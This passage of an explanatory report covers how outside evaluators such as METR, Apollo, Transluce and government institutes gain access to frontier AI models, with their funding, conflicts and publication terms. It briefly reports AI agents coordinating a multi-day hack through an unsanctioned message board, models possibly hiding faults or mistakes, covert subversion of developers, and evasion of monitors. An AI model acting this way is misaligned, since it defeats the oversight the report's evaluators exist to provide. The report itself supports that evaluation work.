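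Such ties would be hard to avoid completely. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have met during their careers. An evaluator that excluded everyone with friends at Anthropic or OpenAI might lack people who understand the systems it is testing. Disclosure lets readers take the ties into account, though they can't easily tell how much a friendship affected a report.

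A company can place conditions on an evaluator's report even if it doesn't pay for the work. METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 without payment, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

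### Anthropic's payment to Accenture

In September 2026, Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, an outside organization whose staff work inside the company they evaluate. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, and Anthropic pays for it directly. Anthropic said it is doing so because the work is important and urgent, but that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years. These figures don't show how much Anthropic will pay Accenture.

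Accenture already had a large commercial interest in Anthropic's success. The two companies announced a joint business group in December 2025, and about 30,000 Accenture staff were to be trained on Claude (Anthropic, 2025). Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days earlier (Constellation Research, *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale*, 2025). If Faculty found a serious fault in Claude, Accenture could lose consulting work that depends on customers trusting the model, even if Anthropic kept paying for the evaluation.

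Accenture still has advantages as an evaluator. It can assign more people than METR, which has fewer than 50 full-time staff, and it is large enough that it could survive losing Anthropic as a client. Anthropic also argued that Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI would help it evaluate Anthropic's models, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership*. The arrangement is not exclusive, and AFP reported that Anthropic was discussing parts of embedded evaluation with METR, which would use its own funding.

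On the day Anthropic announced the partnership, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter on the independence of embedded evaluators. They wanted evaluators to meet at least three conditions:

- Frontier AI companies should not own or govern them.
- They should not have other significant commercial business with those companies.
- They should not accept any payment or reward that depends on their findings.

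Anthropic can pay Faculty a fixed fee and still meet the letter's condition on payment, as long as the fee does not depend on what Faculty finds. The condition on other business is a much greater problem for Accenture, since its joint business group with Anthropic and tens of thousands of trained staff are hard to describe as insignificant. When NPR asked about the potential conflict of interest, Anthropic did not respond. Accenture pointed to the two companies' press releases, which do not mention it.

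A fixed fee can still influence an evaluator that hopes for another contract. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that independence also depends on whether an auditor's business would "dry up" after an unfavorable report. A longer contract that the company can't cancel over an unfavorable finding would reduce the evaluator's fear of losing business, at least until renewal.

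METR appears to meet all three conditions, even though it has disclosed an incentive to stay on good terms with companies. The letter's conditions are therefore a useful minimum, but an evaluator that meets them can still depend on a company for access to the next model.

### Mixed funding and a common fund

Epoch AI is funded by both donations and paid work. Coefficient Giving gave it $22.7 million in general support in October 2026, and Epoch also lists projects with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, including model evaluations. It tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants so that donors don't subsidize its clients, and it uses any profit mainly to support its public research. When choosing projects, Epoch considers whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it publishes.

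Epoch also invests part of its money in AI and semiconductor stocks. It argues that gains on these stocks would give it more resources when its work matters most. The stocks also give it a financial interest in the success of the industry it studies. Epoch discloses this, so readers can take it into account, but an evaluator could avoid the conflict by holding other investments.

Venture capital is another source of funding. Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests models on industry-specific tasks, announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026 and has grown from eight employees to about 30 this year, according to CNBC. The investment lets it expand before revenue from customers covers its costs. But investors will expect a return, so Vals AI can't rely on donations as METR does and will need enough paying customers.

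Companies could pay for testing through a common fund without choosing their assessors. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposed that an independent nonprofit run such a fund, which would select and pay the assessors. An assessor could then criticize a contributing company without losing its fee, because the company could not replace it. The proposal compares the present arrangement with Enron, the energy company whose collapse in 2001 also destroyed its auditor, Arthur Andersen.

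The fund would need firm rules to work. If contributions were voluntary, a company could threaten to stop contributing after a critical report. Companies might also try to influence the people who run the fund. Even with the fund, evaluators would still have to ask each company for access to its models.

### Who is left out, and what credits cannot buy

Without a subsidy, the three-person team could still run its 500 tasks once for $600, but it would probably have to give up the comparison with an older model, the long tasks and the search for rare behavior. Researchers with large grants can pay for these themselves, so the lack of a subsidy mostly excludes students, unaffiliated researchers, academics with small budgets and anyone who can't afford to work unpaid for three months.

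Existing programs also leave gaps. Anthropic gives credits only for the safety and alignment topics it considers a priority, so someone who studies a model's medical advice may have to pay full price. Researchers in countries where Claude is unavailable can't use the program. These limits affect which faults outsiders look for. If a model makes mistakes in a language that few funded researchers speak, for example, those mistakes could go unmeasured even though each test would cost very little.

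A larger grant would help with many of these gaps, but credits only buy more of the access a team already has. For example, NPR reported that SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five working days to test GPT-6 Astra and reduced the scope of its assessment, then received only four. More credits would have let it run more tests in those four days but would not have extended the testing period.

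## What do outside evaluators get when they work inside an AI company?

Embedded evaluators may get a company laptop, a desk, internal records and permission to question staff, depending on their agreement. Since October 2026, six METR employees have had roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. OpenAI's November 2026 agreements with four organizations are narrower. Each covers particular questions, and OpenAI decides much of what the evaluators may see and whom they may talk to.

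Working inside an AI company lets evaluators check the company as well as the model. With training records and monitoring logs, for example, METR would be more likely to find out whether a successor to GPT-5.6 Sol no longer had Sol's faults or had only learned to hide them.

### From one contractor to small teams

In an early arrangement of this kind, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research became an Anthropic contractor in 2024 so that he could use the company's models as an employee would. He was studying how Claude 3 Opus might come to scheme against its developer. He had already done most of the work at Redwood, but the new access let him repeat some experiments in simpler ways and add others.

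Greenblatt thought that outsiders with employee-level access could avoid some of the conflicts of interest that employees have. Anthropic paid him, though he had asked to be paid as little as possible, and gave him no shares. Others replied that a researcher who hopes for another contract may hold back criticism. Greenblatt agreed that this was a concern for anyone who relies on a company for access, but still thought that having no job at Anthropic or shares in it made a substantial difference.

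He studied a model, but METR soon began to examine the companies' safety work. METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, using internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks testing some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's AI agents. The resulting 26-page report went to Anthropic, and METR (2026) shared a redacted version with only some of its own staff. METR published more detailed findings in May.

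METR and Redwood carried out a similar exercise at OpenAI from July 21 to August 11, 2026. Each sent one researcher, who could read internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. According to Reuters, both researchers had an escort on site and used OpenAI devices that "never left the premises". OpenAI received a 61-page report. METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary, gave OpenAI the right to redact sensitive information from it, and could not independently disclose the redactions. They expected more transparency in future evaluations.

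Keeping some of this work private is reasonable because a full account of a monitoring system's weaknesses could help someone evade it. But a reader who doesn't know about the redactions can't tell whether the company removed dangerous details or embarrassing ones.

### Six days on the Hugging Face incident

Outside evaluators had deep access but little time when they investigated the Hugging Face incident. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined how OpenAI's agents had used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a hack lasting several days. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt joined them under contract from Redwood. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises and focused mostly on July 7 to July 13.

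The records covered about 1,200 agents. If all three investigators worked eight hours a day for all six days, they had a combined 144 hours on site, or about seven minutes per agent. In that time they also had to run experiments and discuss what they found.

They therefore left much of the reading to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers", as Mother Jones reported. Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the agents' output often lacked key details, was wrong or overconfident, or was very hard to understand. Most of these agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a minor part in the incident. In one case, an analysis agent described an attack that used stolen credentials without making clear that it was malicious. The investigators found no specific evidence that the analysis agents had deliberately played anything down, but a model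 that judges similar models too leniently by mistake can mislead an investigation just as badly.

OpenAI paid for the tokens the investigators used, which were worth about $400,000 at list prices. This let the agents read far more than three people could, but the investigators still had to check what the agents reported.

OpenAI and the investigators had planned a two-day visit, and OpenAI then invited them back twice. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that the investigators received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. If they had stopped after two days, they would have based their report on the incomplete set.

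The investigators also couldn't run the model responsible for most of the activity. OpenAI said it had withdrawn that model from its own researchers too. The investigators could therefore read what the model had done, but couldn't test whether it would do the same under different circumstances.

OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues stated at the start that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. METR's May report on four companies included a similar statement. This is useful because readers learn whether the missing material matters, though they have to take the evaluator's word for it.

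The investigators also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But they acknowledged worrying that a harsh process might deter developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and said this worry influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. Better publication terms would not remove that worry, since a company could still decline to invite anyone next time.

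### The September pledges and the dispute over publication

In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed bringing outside evaluators into AI companies, and Anthropic pledged to do so. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, promised on September 12 to match the pledge and spoke of "employee-like access". Amodei also said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence".

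In private negotiations, however, both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on October 5, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. By October 8, talks between Anthropic and some evaluators appeared to have progressed, according to one person.

The companies feared that embedded evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Two precautions under discussion were having company employees observe the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. Observers could make staff less willing to speak openly. If the second precaution applied only to individuals, METR could still send different people to each company, though that would strain a small organization. If it applied to whole organizations, METR would have to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI.

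Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

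Some disagreement over redactions is hard to avoid, because the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence about risk. Suppose a new design lets a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. A rival would like to know how the design works, but an evaluator would need to mention it because it makes the chain of thought a less reliable guide to what the model is doing.

Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI who runs Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". Without agreed standards, she said, companies can use their control over access to influence what evaluators report. The researchers' open letter on embedded evaluators also asked for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. By October it had more than 200 signatories.

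### What METR gets at Anthropic

Anthropic announced METR's access on October 15, 2026. Reuters reported that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and internal systems roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* (UA.News, relaying TechCrunch) adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

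Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits to METR, and Anthropic can require METR to remove such material from a report. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes the architecture restriction more narrowly, as covering "certain model architecture details". Architecture is the most likely of the three to cause disputes, since customer data and legal advice rarely explain why a model misbehaves.

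METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. In June, by contrast, METR needed OpenAI's approval for its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. If METR disagrees with a redaction, it can say so publicly and describe what kind of information is missing, but not reveal the information itself.

Suppose METR finds that a model deceives users and traces the fault to one feature of the model's design. Anthropic could make METR remove the description of that feature, but METR could still publish the finding. METR could also tell readers that Anthropic had removed evidence about the model's architecture and that METR considered the redaction too broad. Other researchers couldn't check the evidence, but they would know it existed and could ask Anthropic about it.

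Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking, where regulators place permanent examiners inside the largest banks. METR's daily work may well resemble an examiner's, but METR has less power. A bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic chose METR and takes part voluntarily.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic is developing three tiers for outside evaluators. Those in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge publicly. Those in the third and highest tier have employee-like access and similar publication rights to the second. METR is the only evaluator in the third tier so far.

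An evaluator therefore gains most of its freedom to publish when it moves from the first tier to the second. For a critical report, that freedom may matter more than the office and laptop that come with the third tier. A second-tier evaluator can publish an unwelcome finding based on limited evidence that a first-tier evaluator may have to keep private.

SecureBio is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, after publishing a pilot review of the previous report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights afterwards. Starting with a small task makes sense, because a new evaluator may misread unfamiliar evidence or mishandle dangerous information. But SecureBio needs Anthropic to approve its review while it waits to hear whether it will get more access and rights, so it has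 an obvious incentive to be gentle.

Anthropic said its partnerships other than the one with METR were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. One of them, with Accenture's Faculty, is to cover model evaluations, adversarial testing and whether models behave as intended. Anthropic was also in talks with Hugging Face.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced on November 16 that it had signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that, "based on what each evaluation needs", assessors may receive model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems and technical documents, and may talk with the staff responsible. OpenAI linked the program to the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that several AI companies signed in September.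 Zvi Mowshowitz, who quoted the agreements at length in his newsletter thezvi, pointed out that OpenAI did not mention Altman's earlier pledge.

Apollo's agreement is the most detailed. A team of six will work within OpenAI for four months and examine whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo will assess four claims:

- Training did not reward subversion.
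- Strong tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

For the first stage, OpenAI will give Apollo selected released and unreleased models, training checkpoints, relevant training data, test results, and records of flagged behavior and changes made during training. Apollo will also have access to monitoring systems, researchers who can provide context, and computing power for its own tests. It plans two public reports, one on training incentives and one on the remaining claims.

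When Apollo tested GPT-6 Astra, the model's reasoning often mentioned that it was being tested. Records of internal use could help with this problem because they show models doing real work. Mother Jones reported, citing Apollo's announcement, that OpenAI can still withhold information for reasons of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection".

METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for the results. METR can sample checkpoints, read records of the model's attempts and see what the monitors flagged. It sets its own priorities within the selected run and the agreed access. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to a broader test of its monitoring, but OpenAI and METR have not yet settled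 the test's scope.

Transluce, a research organization, will examine the quality and coverage of the alignment tests that OpenAI uses late in training. The first engagement lasts six weeks, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Both sides intend to do about eight more weeks of work in early 2027, with access to more models and to information on how test results affect release decisions. The second engagement could be more revealing, because a good test does little to protect anyone if the company releases the model regardless of the result.

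Goodfire specializes in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Its researchers will work at OpenAI, analyze models' internals during training, and help find and correct undesired behavior. This could be close to the kind of white-box access that Charnock and colleagues had not seen outsiders try on a closed model by January 2026. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but its findings are primarily for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked much like contract work. He also relayed a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. Goodfire may well make OpenAI's models safer, but its work is a weaker public check than Apollo's.

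### Using what employees say

OpenAI's agreement with Apollo restricts which conversations Apollo's team can have and what it can publish from them. OpenAI approves a list of employees Apollo can talk to. If someone not on the list approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report.

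Apollo can't publish information from these discussions unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that OpenAI switched off one of its monitors for a week. Apollo can publish this if OpenAI confirms it in a formal statement or if Apollo finds the same gap in the monitoring logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it and the logs are inconclusive, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined an attestation and explain how this limits Apollo's conclusions.

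The rule has some merit. The engineer may have misremembered, and a formal statement gives the public something to hold OpenAI to. But OpenAI has the least reason to confirm the most embarrassing remarks. Asking OpenAI to attest to a remark could also reveal who spoke to Apollo, especially if only two or three people knew about the monitor.

Apollo has more protection when its evidence comes from documents or experiments. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but cannot request a removal merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. METR and Redwood could not independently give such an explanation after their summer pilot at OpenAI.

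### The arrangements compared

The table includes the two exercises at OpenAI from the summer, because they show what the company allowed before it signed the November agreements.

| Arrangement | Start | Depth | Duration | Access to staff | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Announced October 15, 2026 | Internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's risk assessors | No end date given | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | No prior approval; narrow redactions that METR may dispute publicly |
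| SecureBio at Anthropic | Announced October 15, 2026 | One chapter of a risk report | Not stated | Not stated | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Announced November 16, 2026 | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | 4 months | Approved staff; others only with OpenAI's involvement | Two reports, after redactions; limits on using what staff say |
| METR at OpenAI | Announced November 16, 2026 | Checkpoints and records from one training run | Not stated | Not stated | Findings, after redactions |
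| Transluce at OpenAI | Announced November 16, 2026 | Selected models; alignment tests and their results | 6 weeks, then about 8 more planned | Approved researchers | Nothing on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Announced November 16, 2026 | Model internals during training | Not stated | Works with OpenAI's researchers | Mainly for OpenAI; some public findings |
| METR and Redwood pilot at OpenAI | July 21, 2026 | Internal code and documentation | 3 weeks | Some technical staff | Broad summary; no independent disclosure of redactions |
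| Hugging Face investigation at OpenAI | Summer 2026 | Records of about 1,200 agents | 6 days over 3 visits | Not stated | Full report, with a statement on redactions |

### Is OpenAI's access "employee-like"?

Critics of the November agreements mostly compare them with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have "very narrow scopes" and that only two of them seem able to talk to employees. That fits the published terms, which mention researchers who can provide context for Apollo and Transluce but not for the other two. She also noted that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal messages on Slack, and argued that an employee with approved contacts and no Slack would hardly feel like an employee. Staff "help you find your blind spots", she said. Even evaluators who may read any document need someone to tell them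 which documents exist.

Mowshowitz objected that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers an embedded evaluator's main job. For example, Apollo could find that a model has never attempted subversion without checking whether OpenAI ran the tests it had promised to run before putting the model to use. METR's agreement with Anthropic, by contrast, expressly covers the company's practices.

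Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired, all closely involved in the Hugging Face investigation, saw the agreements as a retreat from Altman's commitment. Tomek Korbak, who had been the outside investigators' technical contact at OpenAI, called the September promise "just an awkward overpromise". Mikita Balesni wrote that in his last week he had watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access, and had asked colleagues why this was necessary after what Altman had said in public.

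The three may resent their former employer, but the published terms support their main claim. Mowshowitz wrote that OpenAI had ostensibly fired them for sharing information inappropriately in an outside safety collaboration. He did not say whether the firing was justified, but he expected it to discourage others from speaking to assessors. Even an employee on the approved list might therefore prefer to say little.

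OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expected to "deepen these relationships over time". It said assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the list and could get statements from OpenAI about things they had learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

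The lack of standards explains why the four agreements differ, but not why they fall short of the "employee-like" access Altman described, or why OpenAI could not offer something similar to what METR had received at Anthropic a month earlier. OpenAI's claim about deepening access is more plausible, because it extended the Hugging Face investigation from two days to six and has discussed further work with both METR and Transluce.

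A narrow assessment can also be a good one. Apollo's four claims are specific enough to fail, and four months with training records is far more than outside evaluators usually get. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin called METR's part extremely narrow but regarded the collaborations as reasonable, and good as a first step toward broader ones. Mother Jones was harsher and argued that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over much of what assessors examine. (Its parent organization is suing OpenAI over copyright, as it disclosed.)

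### METR's proposals of October 2026

METR published its own conditions the day before Anthropic's announcement. Reuters reported that METR wanted developers to allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access. Apollo's agreement partly meets the condition on openness, because Apollo will list the questions it could not assess and can explain the effect of redactions. The agreement conflicts with the condition on private interviews whenever Apollo has to bring OpenAI into a conversation. Prompt publication is important because a three-month review could describe a model the company had already replaced.

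In October, METR also proposed how outsiders should assess the alignment of unreleased models. It envisioned a broad survey of misaligned behavior, focused on the worst plausible outcomes from a developer's AI agents. It asked to analyze internal incidents too, giving Hugging Face as its example. For independent experiments, evaluators would ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have", including the training code and the company's simulation tools.

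With the training code and enough computing power, evaluators could test what caused a change in a model's behavior, which they cannot do with records alone. Suppose the records show that a model began to hide its mistakes soon after the company added a new set of exercises. The exercises may have caused this, or something else that changed in the same week may have. Evaluators could repeat that part of the training without the exercises and see whether the model still hid its mistakes.

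OpenAI's agreement with METR is narrower than this. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreement's scope was "less expansive" than METR's proposal. METR will study one training run, but the behavior it is looking for might have started in an earlier run or might appear only when many agents work together. However, the run is OpenAI's largest of its kind, and METR can choose what to look for within it.

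### Reports since the pledges

METR reviewed two chapters of Anthropic's August risk report. It published its review of the chapter on misalignment in high-stakes settings on October 20, and its review of the chapter on the risks of automated AI research on November 5. NPR credited outside evaluators with a recent report on how Anthropic uses AI to speed up model development, which had raised concern about AI systems building their successors. That report was probably METR's second review, though NPR did not name it.

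These reviews are weak evidence about what employee-level access adds. METR reviewed the automated-research chapter of Anthropic's previous risk report in May, five months before the announcement of METR's new access. METR and Redwood finished their OpenAI pilot in August, a month before the pledges, although they published the summary on October 22.

If Apollo's four months at OpenAI began with the announcement, they will end around mid-March 2027. Transluce's second engagement should start earlier that year and will be an early sign of whether OpenAI deepens access as it said it would.

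## Which researchers get access, which do not, and who decides?

AI companies choose most of the outsiders who may study their unreleased models. In 2026 the American government began to influence the choice, and in September it reportedly asked two companies to keep new models from British government testers. The table shows what access the best-placed members of each group could get by the end of 2026.

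| Group | Before release | Deeper than public access | Help with costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government institutes | Often, under voluntary agreements | Versions with fewer safeguards | Public budgets |
| Contracted and nonprofit evaluators | A few organizations | Internal records, raw reasoning and, for METR at Anthropic, roughly what staff risk assessors get | Donations; free use of some models |
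| Academics | Rarely | Fine-tuning that any customer can buy; full access to open models | Small credit grants; public computing time |
| Unaffiliated researchers | Rarely | The same as academics | Small credit grants |

### The American testing center

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, made its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described them as memorandums without legal force that covered models before and after release. In May 2026 CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which brought the total to five companies (The Decoder, *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*), but Meta was not among them.

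By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. That count appears to include tests done after release, and it doesn't show how long or thorough the tests were. Developers frequently gave CAISI versions with reduced safeguards or none. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings, where officials can compare a model's answers with secret information about weapons, something no university team could do.

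The public has learned little from this work lately. In November, the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the center, renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent head. Two former officials said that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the administration might soften or suppress findings to suit the industry, while others hoped that closeness to the president would increase the center's funding from $10 million a year.

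Either way, if the center doesn't publish a test, the results can inform officials and the company, but other researchers can't use them to check the company's claims. The rules for such tests were not public either. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House had completed a voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it.

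### How the UK institute lost and regained access

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has about eight times CAISI's budget. In May it had roughly 100 employees and had found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested (The Star, *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, 2026). But it can't compel a company to share a model (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026), so it depends on the companies' goodwill.

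In June, a British minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of only a handful of organizations that had access to both Claude Mythos and Claude Fable before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on September 1 without giving it to AISI first, although American government testers had it. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organization outside the US had access to the model. AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

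Later in September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* recounted that Politico's sources said the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". That is hard to reconcile with AISI's early test of GPT-6 Astra, unless American agencies had already reviewed that model.

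On October 12, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI would be able to test leading models before release. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a syndicated report, treated this as a reversal of the American position. The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* quoted Narayan confirming that AISI was already evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not name the others, so it is unclear whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1.

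Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days, apparently counting from the Politico report. It lasted about six weeks if counted from the launch of Mythos 5.1. Ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access to anything beyond that one model, and the evidence for a wider exclusion comes mostly from unnamed sources.

The British government's secrecy makes such gaps hard to notice. In January a member of Parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI the same early access that Google DeepMind gave it to Gemini 3. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Narayan replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on the models it tests. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company refused AISI access or AISI tested its model in private.

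AISI's December results show why access matters to it. It had spent five months building its hardest cyberattack test so far, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 Astra breached the network in just over five hours without human help, and GPT-6 Astra also succeeded, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI ran the test without the safeguards that normally stop a model from helping with attacks. Without access to these models, it would not have known that its hardest test was already too easy. AISI plans similar tests of other companies' models, but they will depend on those companies' cooperation.

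Narayan did not promise that the access would last. "When you're reliant on someone else's technology," he said, "you have to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome." Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to prepare for another interruption by doing more work that doesn't depend on early access, such as supporting British testing firms. AISI already publishes Inspect, free evaluation software that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use. With Inspect, a small team doesn't have to build its own tools, but it still has to find a model to test.

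### Private evaluators and universities

In late 2026, a few private evaluators had better access than most governments did. METR had employee-level access at Anthropic, and OpenAI had agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. But there are few private evaluators, and most are small. Kevin Werbach, who directs an AI accountability lab at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, told CNBC that the field was "not robust enough right now".

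Evaluators don't always disclose what access they have. In a mid-2026 comment on *Model access for third-parties*, a METR employee wrote that METR had not publicly discussed its actual levels of access, except for models on which it had already published evaluations. METR usually describes its access in those reports. The employee guessed that if a company denied METR what it needed for an unreleased model, METR would complain privately until the release, and would go to the government earlier only if the lack of access left it unable to rule out an imminent catastrophe.

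Other commenters disagreed about whether this silence was justified. Some thought evaluators known to have special access would attract hackers, and other organizations would pester the company for the same treatment. One replied that companies can easily turn down such requests, so evaluators had no reason to shield them. The worry about hackers has some support, since attackers looking for frontier models may have targeted METR in May. But keeping quiet about a refusal does more to protect the company than to keep API keys safe, and a university team can't argue for equal treatment if it doesn't know what others have received.

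Academics and independent researchers once got some unreleased models quite easily. One commenter recalled that around 2023 OpenAI freely gave outsiders the base version of GPT-4, and that they could have got the keys "by sending a slack message". This was easy only for people who already had a contact at OpenAI. Few wanted the base model because it was much less useful than the finished product. Another commenter wrote that non-public frontier models had since become much harder to get and might now require government approval.

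University researchers without such contacts can still buy fine-tuning, apply for small credit grants or study open models. They rarely get raw reasoning, internal records or model versions with fewer safeguards.

### Testing without special permission

Everyone else tests public models under the same terms as other customers. Those terms usually forbid attempts to get past safeguards, and a company that sees such attempts may close the account. The image company Midjourney, for example, repeatedly banned the artist Reid Southen while he was checking whether its model reproduced frames from films. A company could also sue a researcher for breach of contract or accuse them of breaking American laws against hacking.

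*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposes that companies make two promises to researchers. The legal promise would protect them from lawsuits if they test in good faith and follow rules for reporting what they find. The technical promise would protect their accounts from suspension. Both are necessary, because a researcher who is safe from lawsuits can still lose access halfway through a study.

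The technical promise is harder to keep. A filter cannot distinguish a researcher's prompt from an identical one sent by a criminal, and criminals can claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues suggested that companies let independent organizations, such as universities, vet researchers in advance, or at least explain suspensions and offer a fair appeal. Vetting in advance works better for a planned study, because an appeal may not finish before the study ends. But a university is more likely to vouch for its own staff than for a stranger, so unaffiliated researchers would still need an organization willing to assess them.

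A safe harbor would not give anyone deeper access or free credits. It would let a team measure how often a public model helps with a dangerous request without the team risking its account, but the team still couldn't see what the model would do without its filters. A safe harbor also wouldn't cover someone who used the research as a pretext for theft.

Longpre and a larger group extended the idea in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) to cover what happens after an outsider finds a flaw. They proposed (1) a standard form for reporting flaws, with rules for researchers; (2) company programs that accept reports on many kinds of flaws and protect the people who submit them; and (3) a shared center that passes each report to every developer it may affect. The third proposal matters because one flaw can affect several companies. The attacks that researchers developed on an open model, for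 instance, also worked on GPT-4 and Claude 2. Without a center, the researchers would have to find the right contact at each company and follow different rules each time.

Companies have adopted only parts of these proposals. After seeing an early draft of the 2024 paper, OpenAI extended its legal protection to academic research on model safety, although its scope remained unclear. Anthropic's bug bounty program rewards attempts to get around its safeguards, but its credit program gives no exemption for such attempts. OpenAI and Anthropic also let vetted cybersecurity researchers apply for looser safeguards. This resembles the advance vetting Longpre wanted, but the companies do the vetting themselves and only for one field.

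### Restricted release

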